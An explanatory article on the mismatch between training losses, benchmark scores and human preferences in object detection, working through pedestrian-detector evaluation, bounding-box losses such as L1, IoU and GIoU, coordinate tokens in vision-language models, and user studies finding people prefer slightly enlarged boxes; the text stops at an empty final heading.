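# The gap between training objectives and human preferences in vision and language models

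## Preferences, tasks, losses and scores

The gap between training objectives and human preferences is the difference between what people want from a machine-learning model and what improves its results on the measures used to train and rank it. A preference is a person's ranking of possible outputs for a stated use. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numerical settings inside it, to lower or raise some quantity. Researchers then compare finished models by a benchmark score, which is often a different quantity. The training quantity and the score are both proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for people's preferences. How closely each proxy matches those preferences varies a great deal, and a reader can often work this out from its formula and the data behind it.

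Pedestrian detectors have the same gap between training objectives and human preferences as image generators and language models, but they are simpler. A detector takes a photograph of a street and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 that it contains a person. Automated cars rely on such detectors to determine when to brake.

### From what a user wants to a number

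Passengers and pedestrians want an automated car to brake for anyone it might hit and to drive on when the road is clear. In practice the carmaker speaks for both groups. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a road with poor grip needs about 22 metres to brake, including processing time and a small margin. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their camera images. For this use, a detector that finds everyone taller than that but misses a few people on a distant pavement is better than one that finds everyone in the distance but misses a few people nearby. Other users would rank the two detectors differently. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, mention software that counts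 people to estimate waiting times, for which the person at the back of the queue matters as much as the one at the front.

Researchers turn the wish into a task, meaning a fixed kind of input and output with examples of correct answers. Here the task is to draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. The boxes leave out how far away each person is and which way they are walking, so a carmaker that adopts the task has to get that information elsewhere in the system.

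The correct answers are the annotations, and the people who build the dataset decide what "correct" means. For *CityPersons*, a widely used collection of street images, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) had annotators draw a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet. Software then generated a box around the line, 0.41 times as wide as it was tall, so a person in mid-stride may stick out of it. The researchers had good reasons to do this, because detectors learn better from boxes that line up consistently and older datasets also had boxes for the whole body. But these reasons concern training and comparison rather than braking.

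Other teams chose differently. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) has boxes that reach to the outermost parts of the body; its annotators aimed for an accuracy of two pixels per side, and a separate team checked their work. *CrowdHuman* (2018) notes that the person boxes in COCO, a general image dataset, cover only what is visible, while those in the driving dataset KITTI cover the full body. If a parked car hides all but someone's head and shoulders, the correct box is therefore much shorter in COCO than in KITTI.

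The engineers who build the detector then pick a training loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the annotation. Training lowers this number. The loss usually has one part for the confidence and another for the position of the box. For the position, engineers have often used the differences between predicted and annotated coordinates, but *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) points out that this quantity does not match the one used to score boxes in benchmarks.

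Benchmarks score a detector's boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, since adding the two areas counts the shared part twice. The IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. A perfect match gives 1, and boxes that do not overlap give 0.

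The authors of a benchmark decide how to get from there to a score. In pedestrian detection a box usually counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.5. An annotated person without a match is a miss, and a box without a match is a false positive. The standard score, the log-average miss rate, is a geometric average of the share of people missed at nine settings of the detector, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. Lower is better. (Average precision, the usual score for detectors of other objects, starts from the same kind of matching.)

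Whoever deploys the detector must still choose the confidence above which a box leads to action, and a benchmark score averaged over nine settings does not show which value to choose. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At ten images a second, that is one false box per second on average, so a car would need some further filter before braking. Feifel and colleagues found that the right threshold differed widely even between detectors of the same design that had started from different random parameters.

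### What a loss needs and what a reward needs

Most training works by gradient descent. The open textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction* describes it as checking how the loss would change if each parameter moved by a small amount, then moving the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the left edge of a box is 10 pixels too far right, and slightly increasing one parameter would move the edge a hundredth of a pixel left. The loss would fall slightly, so the algorithm slightly increases that parameter. It adjusts all parameters this way at once, over many thousands of steps.

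The method needs an annotated answer to measure the distance from, and a loss with a gradient, meaning that it responds to small changes in the parameters. Many scores don't respond this way. If a small change to a parameter raises the IoU of a box from 0.42 to 0.4201, the number of correctly detected pedestrians stays the same, so it gives the algorithm no direction for improvement. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a classifier's error rate as another example and notes that engineers then minimize a substitute quantity. This is one ordinary reason why a model's loss differs from its score. Engineers can train on IoU itself by using 1 − IoU as the loss, but the survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains that the gradient vanishes when the boxes do not overlap. The loss is then 1 whether the predicted box is just beside the pedestrian or at the far end of the image.

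Reinforcement learning needs only a number, called the reward, for each output the model produces. Training then makes such outputs more or less likely, depending on the reward. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, applied this method to detectors and other vision models. For each image, they sampled two outputs from the model and subtracted the second reward from the first. If the first set of boxes earns 0.7 and the second earns 0.4, the difference is +0.3, and training raises the probability of the first set. If the rewards were reversed, training would lower that probability. The procedure doesn't specify where the boxes should have gone. A teaching page from Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* compares such feedback to a grade, which shows a student how good the work was but not what the right answers were.

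The reward does not need a gradient, because training only adjusts how probable the model makes its own outputs. Pinto and colleagues point out that the reward could be a user's reaction instead of something a computer calculates. In language models, it often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which output people would choose. But a number alone gives the model little guidance. A detector that began with random boxes would almost never receive a reward, so Pinto and colleagues trained their models to imitate annotations before using rewards. Their detection rewards also relied on the annotations, since they counted how many annotated boxes the model had matched. Such a reward carries over any oddities in the annotators' rules.

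The terms loss, score and reward describe how a number is used, and the same formula can serve as all three. For example, a model can be trained with 1 − IoU (intersection over union) as its loss, benchmarks use IoU to decide which predicted boxes count as correct, and a reward can include IoU as one component.

### Four questions to ask of any of them

Four questions help to establish what a loss, score or reward measures:

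1. Which output does it rate best?
2. Which errors does it count as equal?
3. What does it leave unscored?
4. Whose judgement, for which use, does it stand for?

For the pedestrian detector, the loss and the score already have different criteria for the best output. Many detectors use the focal loss for their confidences. For a single pedestrian it is −α(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the confidence the detector gives to the correct answer and α and γ are constants that the engineers set. It reaches zero only at p = 1. When the part for position is included, a detector reaches the lowest possible loss only if it is certain of every annotated person, reproduces every annotated box exactly and reports nothing else. The benchmark is less strict, and a box with an IoU of 0.55 gets the same credit as a perfect one.

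The only term in the formula that depends on the pedestrian is p, so the loss treats errors with the same p alike. With the common settings α = 0.25 and γ = 2, a person the detector gives a confidence of 0.5 adds about 0.043 to the loss, whether they stand 5 metres in front of the bumper or 80 metres away on a pavement. Lyssenko and colleagues object to this and propose a version that gives more weight to people at risk of a collision.

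The score has the same shortcoming, along with others. A second box on a pedestrian whom the detector has already found counts against the detector as much as a box on an empty stretch of road, although Feifel and colleagues argue that stray boxes disturb a driving system far more than duplicates do. IoU also takes no account of where an error lies. If the detector cuts 10 pixels off one side of the 40-pixel box, the IoU is 0.75 whichever side it cuts, even if one of them faces the car's path. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes this criticism of overlap scores in general. The cut-off at 0.5 also separates errors that a user may well consider equal. The box shifted by 10 pixels had an IoU of 0.6 and counted as correct. With a shift of 15 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.45 and the benchmark records both a miss and a false positive, though a braking system would probably react to both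 boxes in the same way.

Omissions from a test are harder to spot because the result doesn't show them. The usual "reasonable" test set of CityPersons leaves out people who are less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35% hidden. Cyclists, people who are sitting, posters, statues and reflections don't count in the pedestrian score either, so a detector's score is the same whether it finds or misses them. This seems fine for a statue, but less obviously so for someone sitting on the kerb. Zhang and colleagues also trained their baseline detectors only on people who met the "reasonable" criteria. Feifel and colleagues show an image in which the standard test set ignores a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

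They also measured how much the choice of score matters. They trained 44 detectors, eleven copies of each of four designs, and scored them in the standard way. Then they scored them again on clearly visible people within braking distance, counting only stray boxes as false positives. The table gives the average for each design as a percentage, where lower is better.

| Detector design | Standard score | Score for close pedestrians |
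|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 1.9 |

The same design ranks first on both scores, but different designs rank second and last. The evidence is limited because the validation images contain only 348 such close pedestrians, against 1,269 clearly visible ones further away, and the margins of error for the top two designs on the second score overlap. Still, a carmaker using the standard score to choose between the two middle-ranked designs would probably have picked the wrong one.

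The score mostly reflects the judgement of researchers who wanted to compare detectors, and Lyssenko and colleagues note that such measures spread because they are not tied to any particular use. Giving near and far pedestrians equal weight suits an operator counting people in a queue, but not a carmaker. Some researchers have written scores for the carmaker's purpose. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) requires more accurate detection the closer an object is, and treats any object inside the car's safe following distance as critical.

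### Reading a loss as a preference

Every loss ranks outputs from the lowest value to the highest, and a preference is also a ranking, so people commonly claim that a loss can be read as a statement of which outputs its engineer prefers. Some work on reinforcement learning makes a stronger version of this claim about rewards. In a university lecture, Abel and Herrmann (2025) present Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all we mean by goals and purposes is maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. DeepMind (2021) treated reward as the way a person conveys a chosen task to a learning system, and asked whether a suitable reward always exists.

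A competing claim is that describing a loss as a preference can hide what training rewards. Saying that a detector's loss "expresses a preference for not missing pedestrians" is roughly true, but it leaves out that the target boxes have a fixed shape and that distance plays no part. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert argues that the field has treated costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are different kinds of thing. He adds that human preferences, unlike a fixed formula, shift with context and framing. Researchers disagree about whether to give up the language of preference altogether.

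Both claims can be true of the same formula. The operator with the queue wants near and far people to count equally, so she can call the loss her preference with little harm. But if the carmaker calls the loss its preference, that description leaves out the difference between a person 5 metres away and a person 80 metres away.

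## Working out what a bounding-box loss rewards

A reader can work out what the position part of a detector's loss rewards by drawing several boxes that are wrong in different ways, computing its value for each, and noting which values are equal. Training does not favour one box over another with the same value. If a user would prefer one of those boxes, the loss leaves out something the user wants.

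### Errors in coordinates and errors in overlap

Early detectors used losses that compare coordinates. The L1 loss adds up the absolute differences:

L1 = |x₁ − x₁\*| + |y₁ − y₁\*| + |x₂ − x₂\*| + |y₂ − y₂\*|

Here (x₁, y₁) is the top-left corner of the predicted box, (x₂, y₂) is its bottom-right corner, and the stars mark the annotated values.

Suppose the annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector gets every coordinate wrong by 10. The predicted box may then be too large on all sides (120 by 120), too small on all sides (80 by 80), or the right size but shifted 10 pixels right and 10 down. The L1 loss is 40 in all three cases, but the overlap differs. The large box contains the annotated one, so its IoU is 10,000 / 14,400 = 0.69. The shifted box shares 90 × 90 = 8,100 square pixels out of a combined 11,900, which gives 0.68. The small box covers 6,400 of the annotated box's 10,000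 square pixels, which gives 0.64.

Other examples have much wider gaps. *Generalized Intersection over Union* (Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues) shows three boxes with the same L2 distance from the annotation (the square root of the summed squared differences) but IoUs of 0.26, 0.49 and 0.65. A benchmark with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would count only the last as correct.

The result also depends on the box format. Many detectors use the centre, width and height instead of two corners. The table gives the losses for the three boxes in both formats, along with IoU loss (1 − IoU) and generalised IoU (GIoU) loss, which adds a term for empty space around the boxes.

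| Predicted box | L1, corners | L1, centre and size | IoU loss | GIoU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | 40 | 40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Shifted | 40 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Too small | 40 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the centre-and-size format, the shifted box has half the loss of the other two because its width and height are correct. An engineer who switches formats therefore changes which errors training corrects most strongly, probably without meaning to express a view about what users want.

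Smooth L1 is a variant of L1 that replaces each absolute difference |d| with d²/2 when |d| is below 1, and with |d| − 1/2 otherwise. Rezatofighi and colleagues trace it to the detector Fast R-CNN, whose author wanted training to be less sensitive to outliers than it is with squared errors. For a box with one edge 40 pixels out and a box with all four edges 10 pixels out, squared errors give 1,600 and 400, L1 gives 40 for both, and smooth L1 gives 39.5 and 38. With squared errors, a few large errors can therefore dominate training. Once a difference drops below 1, the slope of smooth L1 shrinks along with the error, so the corrections get smaller as the box nears the target. Smooth L1 still ignores the direction of each error, so the three boxes in the table all get the same value in the corner format.

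IoU loss depends only on the ratio of a box's overlap with the annotation to their combined area, so a box that is too small can have the same loss as one that is too large. If the annotation is a 100-pixel square, an 80-pixel square inside it and a 125-pixel square centred on it both have an IoU of 0.64. Someone cropping photographs for a catalogue would prefer the larger box because it keeps the whole object. For that use, an engineer could change the loss to penalize cutting into the object more than including background.

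### The size of the box

If a 100-pixel box is 10 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 90 / 110 = 0.82. The same error on a 20-pixel box gives an IoU of 10 / 30 = 0.33. The L1 loss on the corner coordinates is 20 in both cases, but a benchmark with an IoU cut-off of 0.5 would accept the first box and reject the second. Large objects also tend to produce larger errors in pixels, so they contribute more to an L1 loss than small ones.

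Engineers therefore normalise the errors by the size of the box. Many detectors start from anchor boxes, which are preset guesses at an object's position and size, and predict how to adjust them. The loss compares these adjustments after dividing horizontal offsets by the anchor's width and vertical ones by its height. If the anchors have the right size, the 10-pixel shift counts as 0.1 for the large box and 0.5 for the small one. The detector R-CNN also used a logarithmic scale for widths and heights, so that a box 10% too wide has the same error at any size. On this scale, a box that is too small has a larger error than one that is too large by the same number of pixels. In the earlier example, a width of 120 instead of 100 is an error of 0.18, while a width of 80 is an error of 0.22.

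IoU needs no such adjustment, because enlarging the whole picture leaves it unchanged. Whether a user wants errors measured relative to size depends on the task. A program that clicks on the middle of a button can tolerate a larger error on a large button, so relative errors suit it. An inspector who measures cracks from their boxes may want the same accuracy in millimetres for long and short cracks, so raw pixel differences are closer to what she needs.

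### Boxes that do not overlap

Under IoU loss, gradient descent cannot move a box that misses the object entirely, because the loss is 1 for every box that doesn't overlap the object. *Distance-IoU Loss* demonstrates this with a simulation that applies gradient descent directly to boxes, without photographs or a neural network. Across 1,715,000 combinations of position, size and shape, the boxes that started with no overlap never moved under IoU loss.

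Rezatofighi and colleagues repaired this by drawing the smallest box C that encloses both the predicted and the annotated box:

GIoU loss = 1 − IoU + (area of C outside both boxes) / (area of C)

Suppose the annotated box and the predicted box are both 100 pixels high and level with each other. Horizontally, the annotated box runs from 0 to 100 pixels and the predicted box from 150 to 250. The enclosing box is 250 by 100 pixels, or 25,000 square pixels, of which the two boxes cover 20,000. The empty share is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.2, so the loss is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the predicted box ran from 1,000 to 1,100 instead, the loss would be 1.82. Moving the first predicted box one pixel towards the annotated box lowers its loss from 1.2 to 1.197, so gradient descent can now move the prediction towards the object.

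However, the loss also falls when the predicted box grows, because a bigger box fills more of the empty space. Stretching its left edge one pixel towards the object lowers the loss to 1.196, and stretching its right edge one pixel away from the object also lowers it, to 1.199. *Distance-IoU Loss* found that the predicted box first grows until it reaches the object, then shrinks to fit. In one illustration, the box still did not match the object after 400 steps, whereas it took 120 steps to match with a loss that adds the distance between the two centres.

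GIoU also stops helping when one box lies inside the other. The enclosing box is then the larger of the two, so there is no empty space and the loss is the same as IoU loss. A 50-pixel box inside a 100-pixel annotation gets the same loss whether it sits in the middle or in a corner.

*SCALoss* (2021) points out that the gradient is also poor when boxes overlap only slightly, and proposes aligning their sides and corners. Some detectors add L1 to GIoU, as *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) notes. Both changes are meant to help training move predicted boxes toward their targets. A driver gains little from a box that misses a pedestrian by 50 pixels rather than 900, but the loss has to reflect that difference for the detector to improve.

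### Coordinates written as tokens

Many vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, write bounding boxes the way they write sentences, one token at a time. A token is a unit such as a word, a digit or a special symbol. In *Pix2seq*, Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) trained a detector this way. They divided the coordinates into 2,000 bins, gave each bin its own token, and described each object with five tokens: four for the corner coordinates and one for the class. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. For each token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token.

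The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct bin. Suppose the correct bin is 323, and each bin is one pixel wide. One model gives bin 323 a probability of 0.4 and bin 324 a probability of 0.6. A second model gives 0.4 to bin 323 and 0.6 to bin 723. Both have a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, but if each outputs its most likely token, the first is off by one pixel and the second by 400. A third model gives 0.3 to the correct bin and splits the rest among the two nearest bins on each side. Its loss is higher, at 1.20, even though its output can't be off by more than two pixels.

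Despite this, Chen and colleagues got good results on COCO, measured by average precision (AP). To compute AP, a benchmark ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and averages the share that are correct as the detector finds more of the objects. COCO repeats this at ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95 and takes the mean. With ResNet-50, a common image network, Pix2seq scored 43.0. DETR, a detector with losses designed for boxes, and a version of the detector Faster R-CNN trained with GIoU loss both scored 42.0.

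A likely explanation is that the model learns from the data which bins are near each other, although the formula, unlike L1, doesn't include this information. Annotators don't place edges with perfect consistency, so across many similar images where the model predicts bin 323, the correct answer is sometimes 324 but almost never 723. The model therefore lowers its average loss by spreading probability over nearby bins.

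Cross-entropy also gave every token in Pix2seq the same weight, so a class label counted as much as the edge of a box, and a small object as much as a large one. Chen and colleagues mention that tokens could be weighted by type or object size. They also found that the model tended to stop before listing every object, and suggest that this is partly because annotators had missed some objects.

More recent systems use the same basic method but try to make training account for geometry again. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, built Rex-Omni, a vision-language model with 1,000 coordinate tokens. They argue that cross-entropy makes precise boxes hard to learn, because an error of a pixel or so can cause a disproportionately large loss. They also point out that the model always sees the correct earlier tokens during training, so it gets no practice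 at continuing from its own mistakes, and when used, it may list the same object twice. To address both problems, they trained the model on 22 million examples with cross-entropy, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards calculated from the boxes' geometry.

Another approach changes the tokens. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents each coordinate as three digits, with separate tokens for hundreds, tens and ones and for the horizontal and vertical axes. On RefCOCO, where the model must find the object that a phrase describes, 31.7% of boxes had an IoU of at least 0.95, compared with 26.3% for a carefully tuned model with one token per coordinate.

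Writing bin numbers as digits solves only part of the problem. Bins 323 and 324 differ in one token, but so do 323 and 723, which are 400 bins apart, while the neighbours 299 and 300 differ in all three. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised training still optimises token probability rather than box quality, and they too add a geometric reward afterwards.

Other researchers change the loss itself. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes a loss whose targets account for each token's distance from the correct one, so that a near miss is penalized less than a distant one. On RefCOCO images where a model trained with this loss and one trained with ordinary cross-entropy both drew a wrong box, the first had a mean IoU of 0.40 and the second 0.31. The first model's misses were closer, as one would hope, since cross-entropy by itself doesn't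 take the distance between tokens into account.

*IoU-PD* (2026) keeps the digits but weights them as it trains one model to imitate another. A coordinate token gets more weight if the predicted box overlaps poorly with the target, if that coordinate is far off, or if the digit is more significant, so an error in the hundreds place counts for more than one in the ones place. *Falcon Perception* (2026) predicts coordinates in a separate part of the network, but still as a choice among 1,024 bins per axis. It also puts object sizes on a log scale, much as R-CNN did.

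### Choosing a loss because it trains well

Rezatofighi and colleagues trained standard detectors with different position losses and compared their AP. The original loss was smooth L1 for Faster R-CNN and squared error for YOLO v3. The AP figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Detector and test set | Original loss | IoU loss | GIoU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 37.0 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
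| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 36.4 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| YOLO v3, PASCAL VOC | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| YOLO v3, COCO | 31.4 | 32.1 | 33.3 |

"Generalized Intersection over Union" argues that the best loss for a given score is the score itself. Its results table partly supports this, since IoU loss beat the coordinate losses in every row. But GIoU loss matched or beat IoU loss in every row, so the loss closest to the score was not the best one to train on.

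On COCO, GIoU loss gained 1.2 points over IoU loss with YOLO v3 and nothing with Faster R-CNN. This fits the explanation about boxes that do not overlap. Faster R-CNN starts from a denser set of anchors than YOLO v3, so more of its boxes touch an object from the start and the extra term in GIoU makes less difference. *Distance-IoU Loss* also reports almost no difference for Faster R-CNN on COCO, with 37.93 for IoU and 38.02 for GIoU. A loss that also accounts for centre distance and aspect ratio reached 38.65, though it did slightly worse than IoU loss on small objects. Both papers give a single figure for each loss, so differences of a tenth of a point may be chance.

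The comparison also depended on the weight given to the position loss. A detector's full loss adds a position loss to a classification loss, and IoU losses are on a different scale from smooth L1. Rezatofighi and colleagues multiplied theirs by 10 for Faster R-CNN, while *Distance-IoU Loss* used 12. These weights only balance two quantities with different units, so they don't show that the engineers valued position ten or twelve times as much as class.

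Even losses that rank boxes identically can train different detectors. He, Erfani and colleagues (2021) studied the loss 1 − IoU^α in *Alpha-IoU*, where the engineer chooses the constant α. For any two predictions of the same object, the one with the higher IoU has the lower loss, whatever the value of α. But with α = 3, a small improvement in a box at IoU 0.9 lowers the loss 2.4 times as much as it would under ordinary IoU loss, while the same improvement at IoU 0.3 lowers it only about a quarter as much as it would under ordinary IoU loss. He and colleagues report that losses of this kind consistently beat existing IoU losses across several detectors and datasets, and that α = 3 worked well in most cases.

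Training adds up the loss over many objects. Suppose one detector reaches IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3 on two objects, and another reaches 0.6 on both. Ordinary IoU loss totals 0.8 for each detector. With α = 3, the totals are 1.24 for the uneven detector and 1.57 for the even one, so the uneven detector has the lower loss. A benchmark with a cut-off of 0.5 would score the even detector higher because it finds both objects, while one with a cut-off of 0.75 would score the uneven detector higher. The choice of α therefore affects both how quickly the model learns and which objects it learns to box well. An engineer who picks α = 3 because it raises AP has traded accuracy on some objects for accuracy on others, which users might not accept.

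In *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019) tried to automate the choice of loss. "Loss-metric mismatch" is their name for the problem that a default loss often approximates the score poorly. Their method uses reinforcement learning to train a second, small network that adjusts the loss while the main model learns by gradient descent. After each short stretch of training, the small network can raise or lower each setting of the loss slightly, or leave it alone. It receives a reward of +1 if the score on held-out examples improved and −1 if it got worse.

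Huang and colleagues tested this on image classification and on learning which images are similar, but not on boxes. It performed considerably better than fixed losses, and a network trained to adjust the loss on one task could do so on others. Part of the gain came from easier optimisation. They point out that a model's predictions are very different early in training and near the end, so the most useful loss may change during training. In classification, their loss could treat similar classes as one group at first and separate them later. A user who wants the classes told apart needs the finished model to do this, whatever loss the engineers used halfway through training.

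## Checking detection scores against the boxes people prefer

Researchers usually choose between box losses by average precision (AP). That choice helps users only if detectors with a higher AP draw boxes that people prefer. Several user studies have tested this, and the clearest mismatch they found between AP and human preference is in box size.

### How average precision is calculated

Suppose a photograph contains three dogs, A, B and C, and a detector returns four boxes. The benchmark ranks the boxes by confidence and works down the list. It matches each box to the annotated dog it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches the cut-off. If several boxes qualify for the same dog, the one with the highest confidence gets the match, as *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More* (2019) explains. With a cut-off of 0.5, the list looks like this:

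| Confidence | Box is on | IoU | Correct | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | dog A | 0.92 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | a bush | 0 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | dog B | 0.78 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | dog C | 0.57 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of dogs found so far. Plotting one against the other gives the precision-recall curve, and AP is roughly the area under it. COCO samples the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall levels. At each level it takes the highest precision at that recall or beyond, which *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes as a way to smooth out wiggles. Here that precision is 1 up to a recall of one third and 0.75 after that, so the average over the 101 levels is 0.83.

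COCO then repeats the calculation with stricter cut-offs, in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. From 0.60 the box on dog C no longer counts, and AP drops to 0.55. From 0.80 only the box on dog A counts, and AP drops to 0.34. At 0.95 no box counts. The mean of the ten AP values is 0.49. On a real dataset, COCO ranks the boxes from all images together for each class, then averages AP over the classes to get mAP.

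AP doesn't reflect some things a person looking at the photograph would notice. If the detector added twenty boxes on empty grass with a confidence of 0.01, AP would still be 0.49, because those boxes would rank below every correct one. AP also relies on IoU, which doesn't show whether a box is too large or too small.

### Enlarged boxes

In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) constructed boxes around objects in COCO photographs and used them in four online surveys with more than 70 participants. In the first survey, each of 72 images had a large box and a small box with the same IoU. People preferred the large box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whatever the size of the object. At 0.9 they often had no preference, since the two boxes look almost alike.

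The geometry helps to explain this. At an IoU of 0.5, the large box has twice the area of the annotated box and contains all of it, while the small one leaves half of it out. In a second survey, participants accepted or rejected one box at a time. They accepted most large boxes even at an IoU of 0.3, which is below every COCO cut-off. They accepted most small boxes only at 0.7 and above, or at 0.5 if the object was large.

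The other two surveys kept the IoU at 0.5 and shifted the box. For objects with a distinct front and back, people preferred a box that covered the front, which they could use to identify the object. The participants were members of research groups and the researchers' peers, so they may not be typical users.

Real detectors make less regular errors than those in these constructed boxes, so Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024) tested the output of Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Cascade Mask R-CNN in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*. On COCO, all three detectors drew boxes that were too large about as often as too small. The researchers selected 90 images covering small, medium and large objects and IoUs from 0.5 to 1, and rescaled each detected box to 0.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 2 times its area. In total, 123 participants (36 to 48 per detector) compared the rescaled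 boxes with the original and chose whichever boxes best identified the object.

For all three detectors, people chose enlarged boxes most often, even when the original already had an IoU above 0.9. They had no consistent favourite between the two enlargements, except that they preferred the 2× box for small objects. With Faster R-CNN, 57% of the answers favouring larger boxes included both enlargements, 19% included only the 1.5× box and 24% only the 2× box.

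AP gives almost the opposite ranking. The table shows how each rescaling changed AP, in percent. AP50 is AP at the 0.5 IoU cut-off alone. The second column gives the IoU that a perfect box would have after rescaling.

| Area factor | IoU of a perfect box | Faster R-CNN, AP | Faster R-CNN, AP50 | RetinaNet, AP | Cascade Mask R-CNN, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
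| 0.67 | 0.67 | 5.1 | 37.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 36.7 | 54.1 | 37.4 | 39.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 38.4 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A perfect box enlarged to 1.5 times its area still covers the whole annotated box, so the intersection is the annotated area, the union is 1.5 times that, and the IoU is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. This passes four of COCO's ten cut-offs. Even a perfect detector would therefore score at most 40 after this change, and at most 10 if its boxes doubled in area. Real boxes already have errors, so most of them fall below even the lowest cut-off when doubled. The visible change is modest, since a 100-pixel square grows to 122 pixels a side at 1.5 times the area and 141 at twice the area.

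The way the researchers grouped the answers may somewhat overstate the preference for larger boxes over the original size. An answer counted as favouring larger boxes if it included either or both of the two enlarged versions, but as favouring the original size only if it chose the original box alone. The comparison between larger and smaller boxes doesn't have this problem, because there were two of each.

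### A loss that tolerates large boxes

Strafforello and colleagues changed the smooth L1 loss for width and height so that the detector itself would predict larger boxes. They multiplied the loss by √α when the predicted side was too short and divided it by √α when the side was too long. With α = 1, this is the ordinary loss. With α = 10, the loss for a side that is 5 pixels too short is ten times the loss for one that is 5 pixels too long.

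For any α, the loss is still zero when the box matches the annotation exactly, so the tight box remains the best possible output. The boxes grow only because the detector can't predict the annotation exactly. Suppose that, among objects the detector can't tell apart, the annotated width is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110 pixels. Predicting 100 minimizes the expected L1 loss. With α = 10, the best prediction is about 108, because the loss penalizes a box that is too narrow much more than one that is too wide. In general, the best prediction is too wide in a fraction α / (1 + α) of cases, or 91% for α = 10. This fits Strafforello and colleagues' observation that, after further training with α = 10, 80% to 90% of the detectors' boxes were larger than the annotation.

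The enlargement therefore depends on how uncertain the detector is, and only indirectly on viewers' preferences. A more accurate detector trained with the same α would draw tighter boxes, although participants wanted larger boxes even where the detector was already accurate.

The average box grew to about 1.2 times the annotated size with α = 10, and to between 1.34 and 1.41 times with α = 100. Boxes around small objects grew most, which the researchers attribute mainly to the extra room around those objects. Measurement errors are probably also larger relative to a small object's size. AP fell as the boxes grew, but only slightly at α = 10. An otherwise perfect box with 1.2 times the annotated area would have an IoU of 0.83 and still pass seven of the ten cut-offs.

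In a final study on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, people saw four boxes from Faster R-CNN for each of 45 objects and chose the one that best identified the object. The table gives the percentage of their 660 judgements that went to each box.

| Objects | Original (α = 1) | α = 10 | α = 100 | Original enlarged 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.4 | 37.1 | 21.2 | 14.2 |
| Small | 17.0 | 31.9 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
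| Medium | 27.9 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 15.8 |
| Large | 38.0 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 1.9 |

The α = 10 boxes came first in every row, but their lead over the original was statistically significant only for small objects and for all objects together. For large objects the two were nearly level. The original also got almost twice as many votes as the box enlarged by a factor of 1.5, which was one of the favourites in the first study. Vote-splitting may explain part of this gap, since three of the four options were enlarged and people could pick only one. Even so, the table supports a mild enlargement, mostly for small objects, more than it supports enlarging every box by half.

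In the individual pictures the researchers looked at, people tended to prefer a tight box when the object was large or when a looser box would have included part of a neighbouring chair. They preferred a slightly larger box when a tight one cut off a candle on a cake or when its outline covered a cat's ears and tail. For the cat, a thinner outline might have pleased them as much as a larger box.

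### What the box is for

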